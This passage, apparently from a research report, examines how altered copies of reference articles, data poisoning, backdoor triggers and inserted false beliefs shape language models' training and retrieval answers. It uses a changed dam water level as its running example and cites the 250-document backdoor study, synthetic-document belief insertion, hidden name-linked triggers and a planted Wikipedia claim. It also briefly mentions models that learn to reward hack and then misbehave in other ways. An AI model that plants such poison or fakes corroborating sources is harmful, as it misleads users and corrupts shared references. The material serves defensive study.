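where *q* is the probability the model gives each number before it reads the page, *p* is the probability afterwards, and *t* is the push that the page gives towards 94. The weight *w* shows how much of its earlier preference the model keeps. A perfectly rational reader would have a weight of 1. On the arithmetic problems, the nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

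If a model first considers 84 a hundred times as likely as 94, a weight of 0.4 reduces that ratio to 100^0.4, or about 6.3 to 1, so the page has to shift the odds much less to change the answer. The weights were even lower, from 0 to 0.44, when the suggestion appeared as a tool's output, which is how retrieved pages often reach a model. These weights may not apply to the dam, because recalling a fact is different from doing arithmetic.

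Even if a model notices an error, it may still repeat it. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed solutions to logic puzzles and, separately, to solve the puzzles with the same proposals provided. The models adopted between 93% and 100% of the proposals that they had correctly rejected when checking. A model might therefore say that 94 looks wrong when asked to check the article, and still give 94 when asked for the water level.

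### An experiment that would isolate familiarity

None of these experiments compares an altered copy with an equally false but unfamiliar text of the same quality. No published experiment seems to have done so, although the literature on conflicts between a model's memory and the documents it is given is large and may contain one. *ClashEval* included both older Wikipedia articles and news stories that were probably too recent for the models to have learned. But the two groups also differed in subject, kind of question, and how much the models already knew, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of familiarity.

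Researchers could test whether models trust text because it looks familiar by writing two versions of several thousand invented articles, with the same facts in different words. They would train one model on the first version of every article and an otherwise identical model on the second. Next, they would change one number in both versions and show both to each model. Each wording would be familiar to one model and new to the other, so differences in style or clarity would cancel out. If the models adopted about half of the false numbers, 1,600 articles in each condition would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

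The training text should leave the number out of half of the articles, so that the models learn the wording but have no correct figure to remember. This would separate the effect of familiar wording from resistance due to memory. The researchers should also ask the models what number each altered article gives and what the number really is. If familiar wording improved only the answers to the first question, it would be helping the models to read. If it also made them give the false number as the real one more often than better reading could explain, that would be evidence that they trust familiar wording.

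The two halves could easily give different results. Familiar wording might make a model more likely to accept a false number when it has nothing to compare the number with, but less likely to accept one that contradicts a figure it learned in training. Altered copies would then be most dangerous for articles that appeared in training often enough for the model to recognise them but not often enough for it to retain every figure. An article about a little-known dam could well fit that description.

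## What altered copies change in a model's training

When a model's training text includes both versions of the dam article, the same sentence appears with 84 in one and 94 in the other. How often each figure appears in that sentence probably has the most influence on which one the model learns. The best-known experiments with small amounts of poisoned data tested something rather different, so their numbers may not apply here.

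### How a model learns a figure

During training, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. Training on a sentence that gives the dam's maximum safe water level as 84 metres makes the model a little more likely to predict 84 after the words that precede it. The probabilities must add up to 1, so other continuations, including 94, become less likely overall. Training on the altered copy, which gives the level as 94 metres, pushes the model towards 94 and away from 84.

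Suppose a fraction *q* of the passages say 94 and the rest say 84. The average penalty that training tries to reduce for this word is

−(1 − *q*) log *p*₈₄ − *q* log *p*₉₄,

where *p*₈₄ and *p*₉₄ are the probabilities the model gives the two figures. The penalty is lowest when *p*₉₄ equals *q*. A model that fitted its training text perfectly would therefore reproduce the proportions in that text. With one altered copy among 20 versions, it would give 94 a probability of 5%. A chatbot that always chose the likeliest word would answer 84 every time, while one that chose words at random according to their probabilities would answer 94 about once in 20 tries.

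Real models don't fit rare facts nearly this well. One reading leaves a weak tendency, which training on other text can gradually erase. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes models trained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a running count of how often a given fact had appeared in each model's training. The researchers plotted recall against that count because they found no clear point at which a model had learned a fact. In *LMEnt* (2025), a fact counted as learned if the model could answer at least one question about it. Models kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training, and a fact's frequency did not fully explain which ones they retained.

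### Whether training favours the truth

True statements may have no advantage in training over false ones that follow a consistent rule, even though the true ones fit with everything else in the training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, and the rest was spread over all the errors that could have occurred. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, so the model had no preference for the truth. Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

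When the false solutions followed the consistent rule, the model preferred whichever version was more common. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. Krestnikov also changed names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and changed text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

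These models were much smaller than commercial ones, and one of the false rules did slightly worse than the truth. But the dam's water level may have even less protection than the mathematics did. A model can learn how to do a sum from other sums, but it can't work out the correct figure of 84 from facts about other dams. The rest of the article would help only if it ruled out 94, for instance by giving the wall's height as 90 metres.

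The random errors suggest why coordinated copies are more dangerous than careless ones. When Krestnikov gave each problem four different wrong solutions, the correct one still got 36% of the probability, although it made up a fifth of the text. Twenty careless copyists would probably mistype the water level in many different ways, so 84 could remain the most likely figure even if most copies were wrong. If the altered copies all give 94, however, they reinforce one another.

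*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) comes close to reproducing altered copies in an experiment. The researchers continued training a model on pairs of biographies identical except for one detail, such as the person's university. They then gave the model the start of a sentence about where the person studied and traced both answers inside the model. A model that has seen both versions can evidently retain both, so one that answers 84 may also have learned 94.

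### Copies, repeats and the final share

An altered copy's effect depends on its share of the mentions the model trains on, which can be very different from its share on the web. The table applies this to the dam, with an original, 18 exact mirrors and one altered copy, and assumes that every mention counts equally.

| Text used for training | Mentions of 84 | Mentions of 94 | Share for 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
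| All 20 pages | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| The pages left after removing exact duplicates | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Those two pages, plus Wikipedia's own version three times | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| The altered copy only, because the crawler missed the rest | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The third row reflects a common practice. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) reports that the builders of The Pile, a widely used training collection, gave Wikipedia about three times its natural weight, and that the builders of two other collections gave it two to five times. The extra weight helps the canonical source, but not every developer adds it. The Olmo researchers used only part of their Wikipedia text.

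The last row shows why obscure facts are more vulnerable to altered copies than famous ones. If only one encyclopedia article gives a dam's water level, a single altered copy could supply half or all of the mentions. But a model may not learn either figure from one or two mentions, and would then answer with a guess.

A model may also give some mentions of a fact more weight than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and trained Llama 2 7B on contradictory biographies of each, written in different styles. The model gave a higher probability to facts from newspaper-style biographies than to those from novel-style ones in 63.9% of comparisons, and correct spelling beat poor spelling in 59.5%. When the researchers added the names of made-up newspapers, the model came to favor facts from newspapers that agreed with most of the other training text.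 The original dam article and its altered copy have the same style, so style gives neither an advantage, but both might outweigh a casual forum post in which an engineer gives the correct figure.

### Order and variety

Developers usually shuffle the text in the main stage of training, so it is random whether 84 or 94 comes last. The order matters more if they later update the model with newer pages that include the altered copy but not the original.

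*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a harsh version of such an update. The researchers took facts such as Germany's capital, replaced each answer with a wrong one, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the false versions. They then asked the model about each fact in ten different ways.

| Answers after training on the false version | Facts the model had known | Facts it had not known |
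|---|---|---|
| False answer only | 29.1% | 55.6% |
| Both true and false answers | 37.2% | – |
| True answer only | 12.2% | 7.1% |
| Neither | 21.4% | 37.2% |

The model could still give the true answer for about half of the facts it already knew, because of its prior knowledge. But for two-thirds of those facts, it now gave the false answer to at least some wordings of the question, so a user might get 84 or 94 depending on the phrasing.

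Newer facts can also displace older ones without erasing them. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact after another. Some facts taught by repeating the same statement later became useless for answering questions, and the model often gave the most recently taught fact instead. Yet the original statements kept about 69% of the rise in probability that training had given them. Only three facts taught with varied examples were lost in this way.

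This suggests a weakness of altered copies. They repeat a false figure in almost exactly the same words, so a model might learn to complete the encyclopedia's sentence with 94 but not use that figure when someone asks about the dam in other words. Similarly, in DFRLab's audit, Llama recalled an RT article almost verbatim, which showed that it had memorised the text but not that it would repeat the article's claims when asked about them.

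### False medical articles

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation and compared the resulting models with uncorrupted ones. One version of the attack used 2,000 articles to replace one million of 100 billion tokens, according to the paper as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the attack increased harmful completions by 4.8%.

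The corrupted models did as well as the others on the standard benchmarks for medical models, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the corruption. A change to one dam's water level would be even harder to find with a general test. Alber and colleagues did catch 91.9% of the harmful content by checking the models' output against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships.

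This is good evidence that a small amount of false text can affect a model's answers even when the collection contains plenty of sound medical writing. But the false articles were AI-generated pieces written to mislead, not altered copies. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, gives the example of an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The researchers measured harmful answers on the targeted subjects, not whether one specific figure had replaced another.

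The percentage of tokens is also a poor guide to altered copies, because nearly all of their text is accurate. A million tokens would hold 1,250 copies of the altered dam article, at about 800 tokens each. Those copies would contain 1,250 false water levels and about 750,000 words of accurate text.

### What the 250-document result means

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, is the source of the most widely quoted number in this field. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack.

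The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the input. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger but otherwise write normally.

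The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents scattered through the training data, but it worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

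The result does not mean that 250 altered copies can change any fact. Ordinary text would hardly ever contain the trigger, so gibberish followed it nearly every time it appeared in training, and the rest of the training text did not train the model to produce anything else after it. By contrast, every accurate article about the dam trains the model to give the water level as 84 metres.

The finding that unrelated text offers little protection probably does carry over. Adding a million recipes to the training data would do about as little to protect the figure of 84 as the extra clean text did to stop the backdoor, but adding 20 accurate articles about the dam might help a lot. Establishing 94 could therefore take well under 250 copies if almost nobody else mentions the fact, and far more if the fact is famous. No published experiment seems to have measured how many copies are needed.

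How long a backdoor lasts is also uncertain. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether backdoors planted this way would survive the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

### Accurate edits to Wikipedia

Brazilek and colleagues studied a real editing campaign by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group of volunteers who made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia articles. The edits added accurate, sourced information about animal welfare to pages on subjects such as supermarkets, restaurants and politicians, and they followed Wikipedia's rules. The campaign changed Wikipedia itself rather than a copy, but the study offers some evidence about how small changes to reference text affect a model.

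The researchers used MAGIC, a method that works backwards through training to estimate how a model's predictions would change if one document were missing. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited passages and 118 random pieces of other Wikipedia text, and repeated this with the documents in five different orders. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were always edited passages. For other questions about the same companies and people, only four to six of the top ten were, which is about what chance would produce. The most influential edits tended to give specific details, such as a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027.

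In another test, a model fine-tuned on the edited passages had a perplexity of 8.4 on animal welfare text, compared with 11.9 for the original model and 12.4 for one fine-tuned on the random passages. The abstract describes the test text as held out from training, but the methods section appears to describe testing the models on the same passages used to train them. That would weaken the result, because any model should get better at predicting text it was just trained on.

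The comparison passages were mostly unrelated to animal welfare, so the tests cannot show that these edits mattered more than other text on the subject would have. The tests also measured how well a model predicts text, not the content of a chatbot's replies.

Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the edits have already shaped how leading models discuss animal welfare. They estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model than in their own experiments, because developers repeat Wikipedia in training and other sites report the same facts. This estimate compares the trillions of tokens used to train large models with the roughly one trillion they assume for their small model, but their influence scores came from fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of which were the edits being tested. In a full training run, the edits would be a tiny fraction of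 the text.

The authors also have a stake in the result. Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, where the research took place, and Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. They disclose their ties to animal welfare research organisations. The paper recommends Wikipedia editing to advocates as a cheap way to influence AI.

### Beliefs inserted with synthetic documents

Safety researchers sometimes give a model a false belief on purpose, for example to see how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. They usually have another model write thousands of documents that treat the false claim as true, and then fine-tune the first model on them. This is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

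Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to insert 24 false claims, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, then tested how deeply it held the belief. After training on the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, for instance, the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

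Most of the beliefs affected such tasks as well as direct answers. They also persisted when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, but this only slightly reduced its belief. Another model then argued against the claim for four turns, and the trained model often defended it with details from the synthetic documents. When the false claim was only asserted in the prompt, the model abandoned it much more easily.

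The method was least reliable with claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The method worked much better with plausible claims about recent events and technical details, such as Roman concrete absorbing methane from the air. A water level of 94 metres is at least as plausible, so its content would not keep the method from working.

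An altered copy is still much less effective than these documents at changing what a model believes. Slocum and colleagues wrote a detailed background story for each claim, with reasons and consequences, and spread it across articles, textbooks and papers. They found that this variety was a major reason the beliefs carried over to new tasks. The altered dam article has one changed number and nothing to support it. Models might learn that number well enough to repeat it but not to use it in, say, a flood calculation.

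Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found further signs that training can make a model deeply believe a false claim. They fine-tuned 25 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim, then looked for activity inside the models linked to words such as "false" and "wrong". This activity appeared when a model repeated other false claims but not when it repeated the one it had trained on. A developer therefore couldn't rely on such a signal to reveal a false figure that the model had come to fully believe.

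As a side effect, the fine-tuning also made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. A few altered articles in a huge collection would be much less likely to have this effect, because they would make up a far smaller share of the training data.

Even a belief that a model states readily may not change its behaviour as intended. Models that learn to reward hack, which means getting a high score by gaming a task rather than doing it properly, can start to misbehave in other ways too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to protect a model against this known side effect by using synthetic documents to insert beliefs, but the beliefs did not prevent it.

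### When clean text strengthens a hidden effect

Adding accurate text to a model's training data can sometimes strengthen the effect of false text. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

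Training for longer on the original lists did not have this effect. The effect also did not depend on text written by another copy of the same model. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which the assistant gave a user named Michael bird names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. At most 10% of its later answers to Michael sounded as if they came from that century. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names raised the share to 71.9%.

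The likely explanation is contrast. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the task always appear together, so the model tends to link the hidden behaviour to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the better clue. Clarke and colleagues describe the strength of the resulting link as

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c)),

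where *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and *q* is how similar the clean ones are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how readily the model links the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values they chose, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%.

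This might matter for altered copies because many nearly identical, accurate texts exist alongside them. If a group of altered articles all carried the name of the site that published them, and the accurate mirrors did not, a model might learn to link the changed facts to that name. It could then answer 84 in ordinary tests but 94 when the site's name was in the prompt. A developer who tested the site's pages separately from the rest of the training data could miss the problem.

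There are good reasons to doubt this would happen. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test training from scratch. The effect disappeared when they removed the names from the number-list prompts, so a copy with no distinguishing mark could not work this way. Their poisoned examples also had little effect alone, whereas the altered dam article states the false figure outright. If most of the site's other articles were accurate, its name would usually appear beside true facts, which could weaken the link.

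## How copies come to count as independent confirmation

During training, each copy adjusts the model separately. With retrieval, the input for a single answer can contain several copies. If four of five retrieved pages give a dam's maximum safe water level as 94 metres, that figure looks well confirmed, even if all four come from the same altered article.

### Why a search returns several copies

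As Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) explain in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, retrieval software typically scores each document for relevance on its own. A question about the dam's water level contains neither 84 nor 94, so neither version of the article matches it better. The rest of the text is identical, so the original, its mirrors and the altered copies get almost the same score and appear close together in the results.

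Putting a number in the question might not help much, because embeddings represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on searches that depended on numerical details, and the models averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared pairs of numbers and found that, in 19 of 24 models, similarity depended more on how the numbers were written than on their values. Numbers such as 84 and 94, which differ by one character, may therefore have similar embeddings.

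Copies can also protect the correct figure. If the top five results are the original, three mirrors and one altered copy, four of the pages give 84. Someone who wanted the model to answer 94 would have to put the altered article on several sites. Some search systems lower the score of a page that overlaps with one they have already chosen, so the model may receive only one version, either the correct or the altered one.

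### What five copies are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a group of related ones is worth. Suppose *k* equally reliable sources estimate the same quantity. Their errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

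σ² × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*.

The average of *n* independent sources has an error variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

If five engineers measured the water level separately, their errors would have a correlation (ρ) of 0 and their figures would count as five sources. Five exact copies of one engineer's figure share every error, so ρ is 1 and they count as 5/5, or one source. If ρ is 0.9, perhaps because some of the copyists checked a few figures, the five count as 5/4.6, or about 1.09 sources. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.11 in this case.

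People who work separately can also make similar errors. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, describes a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell. All had the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, the 13 were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters.

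The normal model suits measurements better than copied facts, which are usually either right or wrong. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were equivalent to 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, and to 1.27 at 0.6. The normal formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, which are slightly too high. Neither calculation allows for a forger, whose 94 is not an honest estimate.

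### When repetition outweighs a better source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how language models choose between conflicting sources. From tables of facts about 373 invented people, places, organisations and other things, they made 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in only one value, much like the original dam article and its altered copy. When that value was a number, they usually changed it by no more than 20%.

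The researchers gave the pairs of tables to 13 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and asked a multiple-choice question about the disputed value. They then credited the tables to invented sources, such as a government registry or a social media user, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

Every model favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Some of this is sensible, as is some of the learned trust in real outlets' names.

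The researchers then set one table from a government agency against a conflicting one from social media users, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media table appeared | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Twice, credited to two different users | 33.9 points |
| Twice, credited to the same user | 30.0 points |
| Once, credited to two users together | 6.2 points |

All 13 models came to favour the social media table over the government's when it appeared twice, but they still favoured the government's when the social media table appeared once with two users' names. Repeating one user's table adds no evidence, yet it had about five times the effect of adding a second user's name. The models apparently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who supported the claim.

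Schuster and colleagues also told the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition, which weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. They got better results by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answers with and without a repeated table, and adding a prompt about credibility. In a test that repeated an unsourced table against one from a government agency, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table.

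These results may overstate the danger for well-known facts. The tested facts were invented, so no model could have learned the right value in training, as it might have learned 84. The models also had to choose between two answers without reasoning first. When the researchers added a third option, "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, but the researchers tested this option only without repetition. The tests used English tables rather than ordinary web pages, and all the models were small or medium-sized by current standards.

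### Copied news and AI judges

Many news articles are innocent copies that look like confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles published between 2017 and 2019. Software linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out the near-copies of many articles.

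They labelled 150 of the matched pairs with an AI assistant's help. In 52 pairs, both outlets had published the same news agency story. Another 40 pairs came from outlets with the same owner, 22 from syndication and eight from press releases, and one was an aggregator's copy. The remaining 27 were false matches, caused by text such as login notices. Removing such text eliminated most of the false matches and left the overall share at 18.9%.

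The researchers then tested whether copies make a model more likely to believe a claim. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how many claims each model accepted.

| Model | 1 report | 3 identical | 10 identical | 3 in different words | 3 identical, labelled as reprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
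| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Three identical reports persuaded Llama and phi4 far more than one did, and a note explaining that the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim from a single report, so copies could add little.

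Gemini 2.5 Pro did discount identical copies. It accepted 64% of the claims with one report and 76% with three identical copies, a difference small enough to be chance, but accepted all of them when the three reports used different words. However, it overreacted to the note. Three reprints provide no more evidence than one report, so it should still have accepted about 64% of the claims. Instead, it accepted none, and it also rejected the true claims that came with the note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about how many sources there were.

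Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. The longer input doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% of claims when the researchers mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports. Identical text can also look suspicious if the supposed publishers are rivals. Acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the three copies carried the names Reuters, AP and BBC News.

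Even when the models could answer "Unsure", repeating a report made them more likely to call false claims true. The share that phi4 called true rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 11% to 59%.

Copies were much less persuasive when a false claim contradicted something the models knew. Phi4 accepted 7% of such claims with no reports and 24% with three copies, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 6% to 16%. A false claim about an obscure dam is probably closer to the claims about invented people, since a model is unlikely to know anything that contradicts it.

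### Models that keep learning from the news

False claims that are accepted can do more lasting damage in a continual learner, a model that keeps training on new text. Metales and colleagues simulated one with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 30-day stream of reports. Another model judged each claim, and the learner trained only on the claims that model accepted. In the main test, each false claim appeared in one original report and ten exact copies.

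A simple rule that accepted any claim with at least three reports accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer than three reports. A model judge worked better, especially when it was shown only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. Limiting the reports this way reduced the share of copied lies accepted by phi4 from 57% to 33%, and by Gemini 2.5 Pro from 63% to 47%. For each of the four judges, the share of true claims accepted fell by no more than 4.2 percentage points on average.

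Many lies still got through because the software missed 8% of lightly edited copies. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and each missed copy looks like a new source. The software recognised none of 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. Comparing names and figures caught most of these rewrites, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source as another outlet's article.

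Repetition had little effect once a claim was accepted. A learner that trained on every copy absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people, and one that trained on each claim only once absorbed 83%. This is consistent with a figure's share of the training text being important, because no other text in the simulation contradicted these lies and the learner regularly reviewed claims it had accepted.

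Showing the judge only one version from each group could hide the disagreement about the dam, just as deduplicating training data can. The software would group the altered copy with the original, and the judge would see either 84 or 94, but not both, depending on which version seemed older.

### Why the experiments disagree

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) also reports a strong effect of repetition. Naphade collected 15,058 web documents on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave four models either different documents that opposed their initial answer or several rewordings of one such document.

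All four models changed their answers more often after the rewordings than after different documents. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 69.8% and 62.9%. With only one or two documents, however, Llama found different ones more persuasive. The effect of rewording also weakened when the input already contained a document on each side, and Llama then gave more weight to different documents.

Ross and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition made almost no difference. They asked four models 1,900 questions about invented events and gave them only documents that supported the correct answer. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were typical.

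| Documents in the input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One document | 72.6% |
| Five exact copies | 72.1% |
| Five rewordings | 71.6% |
| Five documents of different kinds | 87.8% |

The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if repetition affects which claim a model chooses, but not how well it reads. The documents in this experiment did not disagree, so extra copies could not favor one claim over another. Different documents helped because each worded the answer differently, and a model that missed it in one could find it in another. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, every question involved a conflict, and repeating one side made the model more likely to choose it. A search that returns both 84 and 94 is closer to their experiment.

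An altered copy can also mislead a model without being repeated. When Ross and colleagues supplied only one document, the four models together answered 80% of questions correctly from encyclopedia articles but only 53% from social media posts. A model may therefore find the false water level in an altered encyclopedia article more easily than the true one in a forum post.

Even the same model can behave differently in another task. When choosing between two rival values, Llama 3.2 3B was one of the models that favoured a table repeated by the same social media user. But when Metales and colleagues had it decide whether a single claim was true, it accepted none of the 80 false claims if all three copies of a report were credited to one outlet, compared with 71% if they were credited to three. Kawada and Kellis also found that the effect of repeated evidence depended on the model's state before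 it read the evidence, and that most models seemed sensitive to at least some kinds of dependence between sources.

Newer models can do better if they know how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave sets of reports to four models from late 2026 and told them how reliable and how correlated the reports were. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities, judging from the published error figures. Claude Haiku 5.5 was less accurate when the reports were exact copies. Telling it to count each source once improved its accuracy on copies but reduced it on independent reports. Search results don't come with a stated correlation, so a model looking up the dam would have to work out which pages were copies.

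### Asking several models

A user who doubts the figure of 94 might ask a second chatbot. If it gives the same answer, that is weak confirmation if both chatbots read the same pages. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a test in which models from three companies received documents that all supported a false answer. The models agreed with one another at a rate of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time.

Models can also make the same mistakes without sharing documents. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula for dependent sources, the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent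 judges of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

Kohli counted the majority views of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with that majority. Even so, several models that all answer 94 provide much less evidence than the number of models suggests, especially if they found the figure on the same page.

### How a false claim returns to the original

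Copies can also appear to confirm one another through circular sourcing, in which a claim is used to support itself. Suppose a journalist finds the altered dam article and repeats its figure of 94 metres in a news story without naming the source. A Wikipedia editor then reads the story, changes 84 to 94 in the original article and cites the story. Wikipedia and the newspaper now give the same figure, but in both cases it comes from the altered copy.

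This is worse than a false figure on an outside site. As with vandalism, mirrors will spread the 94, and comparing them with the current original will no longer reveal the change. The page's older revisions still show 84, but the edit looks like an ordinary correction because the new figure came from a published source.

Ron Stoner built a shorter circle to test chatbots that search the web. Stoner registered 6nimmt.com for about $12 and published a press release there about winning the world championship of the card game 6 Nimmt! in Munich in January 2025. No such championship exists. Stoner then added the victory to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing only the new site. The work took about 20 minutes.

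Several chatbots later named Stoner as the champion. This was an informal test of a few systems, but Stoner had made up the claim, so they can hardly have got it from anywhere but Wikipedia and the press release. Stoner had written both, though they looked like two separate sources. The claim stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until 2026, when it disappeared within minutes of Stoner publishing an account of the experiment.

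Stoner invented a website from scratch and edited Wikipedia itself, rather than altering a copy of a reference work. The chatbots also had no true champion to find, whereas the altered dam article has to compete with pages that give the figure as 84. Stoner argues that the claim will also have entered every leading model trained after the edit, but that is much less certain, because a model may not learn a fact from one or two mentions.

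Wikipedia's links to the Pravda network show how material from unreliable sites can enter a reference work on a larger scale. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. DFRLab made the count with the Finnish company CheckFirst. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links, Ukrainian Wikipedia 580 and English Wikipedia 133.

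The Pravda network's sites republish pro-Kremlin news from other outlets, so citing one can hide where a claim came from. A Wikipedia article that cites a Pravda page may repeat a claim from the state broadcaster RT without naming RT. A model that retrieves the Wikipedia article, the Pravda page and RT's own report would then have three pages that all take the claim from RT.

These news sites are not altered copies either, and the link count doesn't show how many of the cited claims were false or whether the people who added the links meant to deceive anyone. Some may simply have found the page through a search. On the social network X, DFRLab found 153 user-written fact-checking notes that linked to these sites, mostly to debunk their claims.

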